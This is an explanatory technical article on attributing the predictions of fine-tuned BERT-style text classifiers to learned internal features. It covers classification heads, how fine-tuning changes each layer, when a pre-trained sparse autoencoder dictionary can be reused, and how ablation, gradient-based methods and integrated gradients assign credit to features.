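# Attributing the predictions of fine-tuned BERT-style classifiers to the features they have learned

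## How these classifiers are built and what a feature attribution claims

A masked language model is a neural network that learns language by filling in hidden words. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018; RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT are later members of the family. Adding a small output layer and training the model again on labelled texts turns it into a classifier, which can, for example, sort film reviews into positive and negative or comments into toxic and harmless. Feature attribution traces one of the classifier's predictions to properties of the text that the network represents internally, such as praise for the acting. Word attribution, the more common approach, scores the input words instead.

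These models are small and cheap to run, which is the main reason people still use them alongside much larger generative models. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, whose base version has 149 million parameters and processed about 148,000 tokens per second on a single consumer graphics card. The paper lists document search, classification and entity recognition among the uses of such models at the end of 2024, along with catching toxic prompts and routing queries within larger systems. The evidence of use in 2026 comes from scattered projects rather than usage figures. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes an analysis tool for text classifiers, built by researchers at Northeastern University and the bank Capital One, and demonstrates it on a BERT model that sorts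 news articles. *ModernBERT Bug Severity Classifier*, an undated upload by abhishes, applies ModernBERT to software bugs.

Word scores may not give enough detail to someone who has to justify or debug such a classifier's decisions. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, point out that "trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower, and that a high score for the word does not show which of these the model picked up. Similarly, a high score for "superb" in a film review does not show whether the network represented it as praise for the acting, praise for the whole film, or just a positive adjective.

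### From a review to a prediction

A tokeniser splits the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb." into tokens from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT), breaking up words that the vocabulary lacks. It also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end. If every word has its own entry, the result is 13 tokens, including the comma and the full stop. BERT turns each token into a vector by adding three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for the text segment it belongs to (BERT can also read pairs of texts). In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, each vector has 768 numbers.

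Twelve encoder layers then transform these vectors. In each layer, self-attention lets every token's vector take in information from the tokens on both sides, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "superb" may carry as much information about "acting" as about "superb". Each layer's output vectors are its activations, and feature attribution decomposes them.

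After the last layer, the [CLS] vector stands for the whole text. The classification head turns it into one score $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the head gives our review a score of 1.9 for positive and −1.1 for negative. The margin, the positive score minus the negative score, is 3.0, and the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, about 0.95. It is usually better to explain the margin than the probability, because the probability changes little near 0 and 1. Lowering the margin from 3 to 2 reduces the probability from 0.95 to 0.88, but lowering it from 8 to 7 barely changes the probability.

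### Two rounds of training

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) ran the first round of training, called pre-training, on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. Their procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the original token at each selected position. The procedure replaces 80% of the selected tokens with the special token [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged, so 12% of all tokens are masked.

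The other 3% are there because [MASK] never appears in the ordinary text of fine-tuning, and Devlin and colleagues wanted to soften the mismatch. For accuracy after fine-tuning it hardly mattered: on MNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, the mixed procedure gave 84.2% and masking every selected token gave 84.3%. (How a fine-tuned classifier behaves when somebody masks its input is a different matter, and a serious one for testing explanations.)

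BERT's second pre-training task was next-sentence prediction. The model saw two stretches of text and predicted from the [CLS] vector whether the second followed the first, which it did half the time. RoBERTa and ModernBERT dropped this task. RoBERTa also introduced dynamic masking and larger batches, according to Hugging Face's *RoBERTa*. For ModernBERT, Warner and colleagues also raised the masking rate to 30% and trained on 2 trillion tokens, including program code. DeBERTa's third version was trained to detect replaced tokens instead of filling in masked ones.

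The second round, fine-tuning, starts from the pre-trained checkpoint, the weights at the end of pre-training. Devlin and colleagues added an output layer and trained on labelled examples, updating every weight in the network, not just the new ones. This is still the usual recipe, though the encoder can be frozen and only the output layer trained. Fine-tuning is also quick. On their benchmark tasks they made three passes over the data, and they reported that any of their results could be reproduced in at most an hour on one Google Cloud TPU. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with 67,000 training examples, BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy. Because fine-tuning can change every weight, a feature from the pre-trained checkpoint may have shifted, weakened or acquired a new use in the finished classifier.

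### The classification head

In the BERT paper the head is a single matrix. With $C$ for the final [CLS] vector and $W$ for a matrix with one row per class, the class probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$, and $W$ holds the only new parameters. The common implementation has one more step. According to Hugging Face's *BERT*, the model's documentation in a widely used software library, the [CLS] vector goes through a linear layer and a tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Programmers call this step the pooler. Writing $h$ for the final [CLS] vector, the full head is

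$$p = \tanh(W_p h + b_p), \qquad z = W p + b$$

The pooler's weights $W_p$ come from pre-training on next-sentence prediction, while $W$ and $b$ start with random values. If the checkpoint was pre-trained on masked words alone, the pooler starts with random values too, as a loading message in the forum thread *Is "Some weights of the model were not used" warning normal* shows.

RoBERTa's head looks almost identical on paper:

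$$z = W_o \tanh(W_d h + b_d) + b_o$$

Here $h$ is the final vector of RoBERTa's start token. This head differs in where its weights come from. In an older version of Hugging Face's RoBERTa code, both layers start at random because the head is defined separately from the one that predicts masked words, and RoBERTa has no next-sentence task that could have trained it. A user who asked *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?* noticed that the paper's account of fine-tuning does not mention the extra layer. Anyone calculating contributions should therefore use the head defined in the code, not the one described in the paper.

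ModernBERT changes more. Only every third layer lets all tokens attend to each other; in the remaining layers each token sees a sliding window of 128 tokens. On a long review, then, [CLS] has no direct view of most of the text in most layers. Benjamin Warner, posting as warner-benjamin (2024), in *Add ModernBERT to Transformers*, suggested for this reason that averaging the final vectors of all tokens could beat [CLS] on texts longer than 128 tokens. Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documents both options, with [CLS] as the default, and at least one classifier that a user uploaded to Hugging Face has the setting on "mean". Leaving bias terms aside, the head is

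$$z = W_o \, g(\bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the [CLS] vector or the average, and $g$ combines a dense layer, a GELU activation (a smooth function that damps negative values) and a normalisation step. By Warner's account the dense layer arrives pre-trained. Since ModernBERT's only pre-training task was predicting masked words, that is where its weights must come from. The final matrix $W_o$ is new for each task.

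These details limit what an attribution can find. In BERT and RoBERTa, the head receives only the first position of the last layer, so changing any other token's vector in that layer cannot change the scores. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that [CLS] was the most important "word" in the last layer of their sentiment classifiers. In models that average the token vectors, every position contributes to the scores. All these models apply a nonlinear function between the last encoder layer and the scores, so the effect of one feature depends on what else is in the vector.

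### Features as directions

The usual way to model a feature is as a direction in a layer's activations. An activation vector $h$ is then approximately a weighted sum:

$$h \approx c + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction of length 1, the same for every text. The feature's activation, $a_j$, is how strongly the feature is present at this position in the text, and $c$ is a constant offset. This decomposition is an assumption about how networks store information, and some properties may not fit it.

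There is little reason to expect each of the 768 coordinates of $h$, or neurons, to track a single recognisable property. Some may well do so, and treating neurons as features would be simpler. But the matrices that multiply $h$ can extract a direction that combines several coordinates as easily as a single coordinate, and a language model plausibly has to represent more properties than it has coordinates. Suppose there are two neurons, with praise for the acting along (0.6, 0.8) and mention of a sequel along (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron is 0.6 both for a review with praise at strength 1 and no mention of a sequel, and for a review with no praise and mention of a sequel at strength 0.75. Projecting the vector onto the praise direction separates the two reviews, giving 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

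Kerrigan and colleagues therefore looked for many more directions than neurons in their news classifier. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each activation from a few features out of a large set. Theirs had 6,144 features for 768-dimensional activations, with only 8 active for any one token. They chose the number 6,144 as part of the design, so it is not a count of the features BERT has learned. Some of the resulting features had no clear interpretation, so a learned direction can be as hard to interpret as a neuron.

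### Four different claims

Somebody who reports that "the classifier uses praise for the acting" could mean any of these:

- **Presence:** it is possible to read the feature off the activations at a particular layer and position.
- **Correlation:** across many texts, the feature tends to be active when the model predicts a particular class.
- **Influence:** changing the feature's activation, and nothing else in the vector, changes the prediction or at least the class scores.
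- **Origin:** a particular training stage produced the feature.

A feature attribution claims that a feature influenced the classifier's prediction. Presence and correlation are much easier to establish than influence, and they can be mistaken for it. Kerrigan and colleagues, for example, rank features by measures such as the share of articles activating a feature that the model labels "Sports". One of their features responds to match statistics, and the model gives "Sports" a high probability at every level of the feature's activation. This is good evidence of correlation, but an article full of match statistics also contains plenty of other evidence that it is about sports, and the ranking cannot separate the influence of that evidence from the influence of the feature.

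A feature can be present and correlate strongly with a classifier's predictions without influencing them. Suppose the final [CLS] vector of an invented film-review classifier carries two features, praise and mention of an award, each either 0 or 1, and the margin for "positive" is $2a_{\text{praise}} - 1$. Out of 100 reviews, 50 mention an award, and 45 of those contain praise. Only 10 of the other 50 do. The classifier therefore calls 90% of the award reviews positive and 20% of the rest. Yet setting the award feature to zero changes no predictions, because the margin does not depend on it, while setting praise to zero flips all 55 positive predictions. The award feature might still have had influence in an earlier layer, if later layers used it to work out whether the review contained praise, so a claim of influence has to specify the layer.

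An attribution should also specify how the effect is measured. A feature that accounts for two of the three units of margin in the "superb" review has a large effect on the scores, but removing it leaves the label at "positive". It would not count under a test that only counts flipped labels, which is stricter and cruder.

Yu and colleagues did test influence. Their method, LACOAT, groups the activation vectors of words in the training data into clusters, which they call latent concepts, and explains a prediction by the concepts closest to its most important words. When they manipulated the representation of the most salient concept, the prediction changed 46% of the time at best.

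Showing where a feature came from takes different evidence from showing its influence, because a feature can strongly influence a fine-tuned classifier and still date from pre-training. For example, a model could have learned a feature for match statistics from the Wikipedia text in its pre-training data.

### Faithful and plausible, local and global

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. LACOAT separates the two fairly cleanly. The manipulation test measures faithfulness, while a separate module makes the result readable by prompting ChatGPT to describe what the review and examples of the latent concept have in common, without showing it the prediction or the correct label. ChatGPT's answer may describe the examples accurately, but it isn't evidence that the classifier relied on what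 they share.

Four annotators judged 50 of these explanations, and the generated text mostly helped when the classifier was right but did not help when it was wrong. This is awkward because errors are what people most want explained. But it is roughly what one should expect, since a faithful explanation of an error will often sound odd. In one case, BERT classified a negative film review as positive, and replacing "laughing" with "kidding" was enough to correct the prediction. If the classifier had taken "laughing" as a sign of a good comedy, a faithful explanation would have to include that, even if it seemed silly given the rest of the review.

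LACOAT gives local explanations, each about a single prediction, while the rankings by Kerrigan and colleagues are global and describe behaviour across a dataset. Attributing one prediction is a local task, although finding the features takes many texts. Global evidence does not automatically apply to a single prediction, because a feature that matters across thousands of reviews may be inactive in the one being explained. If a feature raises the margin in half the reviews and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, but it can still decide the prediction for a particular review.

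## Choosing the checkpoint and the layer to explain

Before looking for features, we have to choose a checkpoint and a layer. The activations must come from the fine-tuned classifier, because the pre-trained checkpoint has no trained classification head and so makes no prediction to explain. But the directions for decomposing those activations could come from either checkpoint.

The safer default is to fit the feature dictionary (a set of directions, such as a sparse autoencoder learns) to the fine-tuned classifier and use the pre-trained checkpoint for comparison. A dictionary fitted to the pre-trained checkpoint could serve every classifier that starts from it, and somebody may already have trained one and described its features. However, this only works if fine-tuning leaves the directions roughly where they were. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*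 (2026) repeats the common summary that fine-tuning mainly modifies BERT's top layers while the lower ones stay stable. That is about right for where the largest changes happen, but it doesn't guarantee that the directions in the other layers stay the same.

### Do only the top layers change?

The summary is based largely on *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* by Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020). They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, on SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and on dependency parsing (working out the grammatical relations between words). They then compared each fine-tuned model with the pre-trained one using representational similarity analysis. In each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of tokens in a sample of 5,000, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means fine-tuning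 left the pattern of similarities intact.

For MNLI the score was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5, so even the original study had a task that changed most of the network.

Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, and MNLI accuracy did not drop much until the freeze reached the last two layers. The experiment shows that only a few layers need to change for good accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning still updates all of them.

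Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied where the examples of each label lie in the activation space. Fine-tuning pushed the labels' regions apart, even when a linear classifier could already separate them. In a part-of-speech tagger based on BERT-base, the movements of the label centres covered a range of about 25 units along the main axis in layer 12 and about 4 in layer 2, so the lower layers also moved, but much less. In the upper layers, the distances between label regions still had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the original distances, which Zhou and Srikumar take as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves the original structure. That may be true of the overall layout, but with a correlation of that size, individual directions could still have shifted a lot.

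The length of fine-tuning also affects how far the changes reach. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property from frozen activations. One probe was trained to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The table gives its accuracy on pre-trained BERT-base and the change in percentage points after fine-tuning for five passes over each task's training data. SST-2 is the film-review dataset, and the QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

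| Layer | Pre-trained accuracy (%) | SST-2, 67,000 examples | MNLI, 393,000 examples | QQP, 364,000 examples | QQP cut to 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| 7 | 75.9 | −2.3 | −7.9 | −12.6 | −1.6 |
| 11 | 82.4 | −3.8 | −17.3 | −27.0 | −3.8 |
| 12 | 83.2 | −5.8 | −19.5 | −29.1 | −5.7 |

After full training on QQP, the probe on layer 12 was right 54% of the time, barely above chance. The probe's accuracy on layer 7, in the middle of the network, fell by almost 13 points. The number of weight updates seems to explain most of this. When Mehrafarin and colleagues made a single pass over the full QQP data, layer 12 reached 73.3%, and training on 7,000 examples for the same number of updates gave almost the same result. A classifier trained for many steps is therefore a worse candidate for a borrowed dictionary than one trained briefly, even if both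 started from the same checkpoint.

ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer, is an outright exception to the summary. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) sorted each layer's word vectors into 600 clusters, before and after fine-tuning, and counted a cluster as preserved if at least 95% of its words matched a cluster in the other model. In BERT and XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa), the overlap declined gradually towards the top layers and then vanished. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers overlapped with the original. This makes sense because ALBERT can't change the weights of its top layers without changing those of the lower ones.

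The same method found an overlap of only 52% in BERT's embedding layer, before any encoder layer has run. Merchant and colleagues measured very little change close to the input, so small movements that regroup many words under this strict matching rule seem a more likely explanation than a large change in the representations, which would make the common summary badly wrong. The patterns across layers and models are better evidence than the absolute percentages.

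### Does fine-tuning erase linguistic information?

Here the findings conflict more openly. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight linguistic properties, including parts of speech, entity types and semantic roles (who did what to whom). Fine-tuning on MNLI lowered the scores by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered them by at most 2.9. For comparison, scores varied by about 0.7 points when the fine-tuning was repeated, and using the embedding layer alone lowered them by 6 to 24 points. They concluded that fine-tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting. Durrani and colleagues, however, found that the share of BERT's clusters matching a part of speech fell from 17.6% to 11.2% after fine-tuning on SST-2, and to under 5% in the final layers. The swapped-words probe also failed almost completely after fine-tuning on QQP.

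Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each method can detect. A trained probe can pick out a faint direction and ignore the rest of the vector. Clusters reflect the main differences between vectors, so a probe can still detect a property that no longer shows up in the clusters. Sparse autoencoders are likely to behave more like clustering, because reconstructing whatever varies most reduces their training loss the most. They may therefore never learn a separate feature for a property that survives fine-tuning only faintly.

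The effect of fine-tuning on a feature also depends on the task. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging and then tested how well its activations distinguished the functions of prepositions. Accuracy fell from 87.75% to 83.24%, and all 40 function labels moved closer to their neighbours. Tagging puts every preposition in one class, which would explain why the labels moved closer together. By contrast, fine-tuning on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical, improved the swapped-words probe by 6 points in layer 12. These results suggest that fine-tuning a sentiment classifier will preserve or sharpen the features that help with sentiment, and may weaken distinctions that are irrelevant to it.

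### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning, which is close to what a feature attribution needs. The study covered film reviews, Spotify app reviews and news headlines, at layers 3, 6 and 12. After fine-tuning on film reviews, some layer 3 features were active on words like "cast", "plot" and "director", and a layer 12 feature separated negative from positive sentences.

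This evidence is weak. Nadipalli interpreted only the three most variable features in each case, by looking at a few test sentences. He also seems to have trained a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and then compared features with the same number, although feature 12 in one autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. The paper describes layer 3 as mostly keeping general features, but its examples show the layer becoming more specific to the task. If the examples are representative, they are evidence against the common summary.

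Other recent work measures change with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $A$ and $B$ hold the activations of the same tokens in two checkpoints, one row per token, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same shape, up to rotation and overall scale. In four large language models, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA fell to between about 0.7 and 0.9. So the pattern holds well beyond BERT.

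Many people now use low-rank fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which keep the pre-trained weights fixed and train a small correction to them. Whether this leaves the features alone may depend on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) describes a related method that trains only a small slice of the weights, and compares corrections of rank 1 to 7 on six language tasks. On QQP and another paraphrase task, CKA stayed high up to the final layer even at the larger ranks. On SST-2 and CoLA it fell as the rank grew, especially in the upper layers, so even a low-rank correction can noticeably change the representation in sentiment classification. The QQP result contrasts sharply with the damage that Mehrafarin and colleagues found after full fine-tuning on the same task, but the training method may explain only part of the difference, because CKA and a probe for swapped words measure very different things.

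The encoder studies above mostly cover BERT and its close contemporaries, not ModernBERT. ModernBERT mixes local and full attention, so fine-tuning might well concentrate its changes in different layers, for instance the full-attention ones. For ModernBERT, it is therefore safer to measure where the changes occur than to reuse layer numbers from BERT.

### What goes wrong with a borrowed dictionary

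A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model can be less reliable on the fine-tuned model than the similarity of their raw activations suggests. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small generative model, and passed its activations through a sparse autoencoder that Google had trained on the original model. After fine-tuning on 2,000 MultiNLI (MNLI) examples, the activations at layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the feature activations had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7 the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

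Cosine similarity can stay high even when fine-tuning removes a feature. Suppose every activation contains a constant part of length 10 and a feature at right angles to it with strength 1. If fine-tuning removes the feature entirely, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995. But a sparse autoencoder can exaggerate a change, because its features switch on at a threshold and a slight shift may switch one off. The figure of 0.557 is best read as a sign that the old features no longer describe the activations in the same way, not as a measure of how much the model has forgotten.

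Reconstruction can also fail outright. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i\|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|h_i-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is an activation, $\hat h_i$ is its reconstruction from the dictionary, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. An unexplained fraction of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on CLIP, a model of images and text, and then applied it to the image encoder after fine-tuning. The unexplained fraction rose from 0.22 to 1.28, and only 19% of the original features were preserved.

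They then fine-tuned CLIP again with a penalty for moving its final representations away from the original ones. The unexplained fraction was 0.23 and CKA was a perfect 1.00, but the feature overlap was only 0.67, so the model was using a partly different set of features for the same images. These results come from an image model and a language generator, so the exact numbers won't carry over to BERT. But the reasons for the failures aren't specific to images or text generation, so BERT-style classifiers are presumably vulnerable too.

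A feature's effect can also change while its direction stays the same. Suppose someone freezes the bottom six layers of BERT and fine-tunes the rest twice, once to classify news topics and once to classify sentiment. Up to layer 6, both classifiers compute the same activations as the pre-trained checkpoint, so the checkpoint's dictionary fits all three models equally well. But a feature for match statistics could raise the margin for "Sports" by 2 in the topic classifier and do nothing in the sentiment classifier. Measuring an effect therefore requires the fine-tuned classifier, even when the feature's direction can come from the pre-trained dictionary.

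New features are harder to notice. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and fine-tuning adds a direction with a variance of 1 that the old dictionary cannot express. The unexplained fraction rises only from 0.22 to about 0.23, but the new direction may determine the label if it has a large weight in the classification head. A large dictionary can also hide a new feature. If the dictionary has many more directions than the activations have dimensions, some combination of old features will usually approximate the new one, and the explanation then lists old descriptions for a feature that the pre-trained model did not represent.

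Reading features from the pre-trained model's activations avoids the reconstruction problem but may explain a different classifier. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the generative model Gemma 2 2B to detect machine-written text, then trained linear classifiers on dictionary features from either the fine-tuned detector or the original model. On familiar text, the detector had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 98.0, compared with 97.5 for the classifier based on its features and 91.4 for the one based on the original model's features. On one set of unfamiliar texts, the scores were 75.2, 76.1 and 88.9 respectively.

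The original model's features thus gave the *better* detector for unfamiliar text, which is a useful result in its own right. As an explanation of the fine-tuned detector they would be misleading, because a classifier that scores almost 14 points higher cannot be making the same mistakes. The features of the fine-tuned model reproduced both the strengths and the weaknesses, at least in aggregate. (Similar scores don't prove that two classifiers agree on each text.)

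### Checking both checkpoints on the same texts

Anyone who wants to reuse a pre-trained dictionary can find out fairly cheaply whether it fits:

1. Run a few thousand held-out texts from the task through both checkpoints, with dropout switched off, and store each layer's activations. Leave out padding positions, as *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) does when comparing pre-trained, fully fine-tuned and low-rank versions of the same model. General text is no substitute: Merchant and colleagues found that representations of Wikipedia sentences changed much less than those of task texts.
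2. Calculate CKA at each layer, separately for [CLS] and for the other tokens. Skip [CLS] at the input to the first layer. Its vector is the same for every text there, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros and CKA suggests a complete change that never took place. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes this artefact in RoBERTa-base.
3. Apply the pre-trained dictionary to both sets of activations and compare the unexplained fractions. If the fraction is already high for the pre-trained checkpoint, the dictionary does not suit this kind of text, and fine-tuning is not to blame. Then correlate each feature's activation in one checkpoint with its activation in the other, token by token.
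4. In the fine-tuned classifier, replace the layer's activations with their reconstructions and let the remaining layers run. Record the recovery accuracy (the share of predictions that stay the same) and the average change in the margin. Then remove the features of interest one at a time and record how the margin changes. To compare effects across checkpoints, train a head on the frozen pre-trained encoder and repeat the removals there.

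CKA alone can't show whether a dictionary trained before fine-tuning still fits the fine-tuned model, because CKA ignores rotation. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, CKA would stay at 1, but the dictionary's directions would no longer match the activations.

These measures have no agreed thresholds, but they are informative in combination. If reconstruction is about equally good in both checkpoints and the predictions are preserved, the borrowed dictionary is probably usable. If reconstruction looks fine but the margins shift, the dictionary is missing something small that the classifier relies on, and a new one is needed. A feature whose activations correlate poorly between checkpoints needs a new description, even if reconstruction is good. Training a new dictionary can start from the old one, as Dugan and colleagues did. This saves work and makes features easier to match,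 although each match still needs checking.

### Early, middle or late layers

In a 12-layer BERT, early layers (roughly 1 to 4) change least during fine-tuning, so a pre-trained dictionary and its descriptions have the best chance of carrying over. Their features are also easy to connect to particular words. But early layers contain little context. The swapped-words probe reached only 53.6% at layer 2 of the pre-trained model, against 75.9% at layer 7. To represent "praise for the acting", the model must have connected "superb" with "acting", which it may not have done by an early layer. Many layers also separate an early feature from the scores, so its effect depends heavily on the rest of the text.

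Late layers (10 to 12) have a short path to the scores, especially from the final [CLS] vector, which makes effects easier to calculate. But these layers change most in fine-tuning, and many of their features may do little more than repeat the label. An explanation such as "The review is positive because the positive-review feature was active" can be faithful and still explain nothing. Durrani and colleagues found clusters tied to positive or negative sentiment in the final layers of the fine-tuned models, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. They found no clusters tied to the labels on MNLI, so the problem seems to depend on the task.

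Middle layers are the better choice for most explanations. They have combined words into larger meanings, and there is a reasonable chance that they have not yet reduced everything to the label. However, a feature may be active at several tokens, so its contribution has to be summed over positions. Fine-tuning affects middle layers too, as the loss of almost 13 points at layer 7 shows.

A task that a shallow model can learn is not necessarily decided in the early layers of the full model, so a middle layer may still be early enough to explain. Merchant and colleagues found that BERT cut down to three layers and then fine-tuned came close to full accuracy on MNLI. But training a three-layer model forces all the work into three layers, whereas the full model can spread it over twelve.

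For a sentiment classifier based on BERT-base, layers 6 to 9 are a sensible place to start, with one late layer for comparison. This range comes from the considerations above, not from a direct test of which layer gives the most faithful attributions, so it is worth trying two or three layers if time allows. Contributions from different layers should not be added, because a later feature may carry forward an earlier one. If praise raises the margin by 2 at layer 7 and by 2 at layer 11, a total of 4 may count the same evidence twice.

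## Calculating how much a feature contributed to a prediction

Suppose we have chosen a layer and already know which features it represents. In the last layer, calculating a feature's contribution to the margin can take just one multiplication. Earlier layers have no such formula, and the most direct method is to remove the feature and run the rest of the network again.

### When the head is a single matrix

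Take the simplest head, the single matrix of the BERT paper, and a feature dictionary for the final [CLS] vector $h$. Dictionaries rarely reconstruct a vector perfectly, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep whatever is left over as an error term, $e$. The approximate sum then becomes exact:

$$h = c + \sum_j a_j d_j + e$$

Let $w$ be the head's row of weights for "positive" minus its row for "negative", and let $b$ be the same difference between the biases. The margin is $m = w\cdot h + b$, which splits into one term for each part of $h$:

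$$m = (w\cdot c + b) + \sum_j a_j\,(w\cdot d_j) + w\cdot e$$

A feature's contribution is its activation times $w\cdot d_j$, the amount that one unit of activation adds to the margin. Only the activation varies from text to text.

Here is an invented example. A lukewarm review praises the acting and complains about the plot of a thriller. Praise contributes +1.8, the plot complaint −1.2, the genre +0.3, the error +0.2 and the constant −0.4:

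$$m = 1.8 - 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.7$$

The probability of "positive" is about 0.67. Removing the praise lowers the margin to −1.1 and the probability to about 0.25, so the label flips. Removing the plot complaint raises the margin to 1.9 and leaves the label the same, even though the complaint's effect on the margin is two thirds as large as the praise's. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score text, divides each effect by the original margin, so a value of 1 means the change reduces the margin to zero. The praise scores about 2.6 on that scale.

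The contributions add up exactly, but how the total is divided among features depends on the dictionary. Another dictionary might have a single feature for "good acting, weak plot", with a contribution of +0.6, and its total would be just as correct. The constant also depends partly on the baseline chosen for each feature. If nearly every review in the dataset is about a thriller, the genre feature adds 0.3 to nearly all of them. Measuring each feature from its average instead of from zero would give the genre a contribution of about zero and move its 0.3 into the constant. Measuring from zero compares the review with one that lacks the feature, while measuring from the average compares it with an average review.

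The error term belongs in the explanation even though nobody can describe it. In this review it is too small to change the label, but it could if the margin were only 0.1. Marks and colleagues found that the errors of their sparse autoencoders made up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small generative model, but removing those errors from the activations passed between layers severely disrupted the model.

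With more than two classes, a feature's contribution depends on which other class the predicted class is compared with. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the scores for "Sports" and "World" but doesn't change the score for "Business" contributes nothing to the margin between "Sports" and "World", but adds 1 to the margin of "Sports" over "Business". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend using differences between scores partly because they cancel such shared effects. They also advise checking the individual scores, because a margin can grow when the predicted class's score rises or when the other class's score falls.

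### When the head includes a tanh

The usual BERT and RoBERTa heads pass $h$ through a dense layer and a tanh before the final matrix. The features' contributions still add up in the input to each tanh, but because tanh is nonlinear, its output is not the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose one feature adds 2 inside a tanh and another adds 1, with nothing else present. The output is tanh(3), or about 0.995. The larger feature alone would give 0.964 and the smaller one 0.762, so either is nearly enough by itself. The common scoring methods disagree sharply about who gets the credit:

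| Method | Feature adding 2 | Feature adding 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.233 | 0.031 | 0.264 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.663 | 0.332 | 0.995 |

Removing a feature while leaving everything else in place shows what the output would have been without it. The drops are small here because each feature largely makes up for the loss of the other. This is the score to use to determine whether the prediction depended on the feature.

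Gradient times activation multiplies a feature's activation by the slope of the output at its current value. At 3, tanh is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0099, so both scores are tiny. The method estimates the effect of removing a feature by extrapolating from the effect of weakening it slightly, which can be very inaccurate. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that it can also overestimate a contribution. To adapt their example, suppose the output is $\max(a-1, 0)$ and the activation $a$ is 1.1. The output is 0.1, but gradient times activation gives 1.1.

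Integrated gradients divides the whole output among the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for input variables such as pixels, but it works for features too. The calculation moves all the features together from a baseline $a'$ to their actual values $a$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\big(a' + \alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

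In the tanh example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 0.995/3, or about 0.332, so the features' scores are 0.663 and 0.332. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. However, a feature's score does not measure the effect of removing it. The larger feature has a score of 0.663, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.233.

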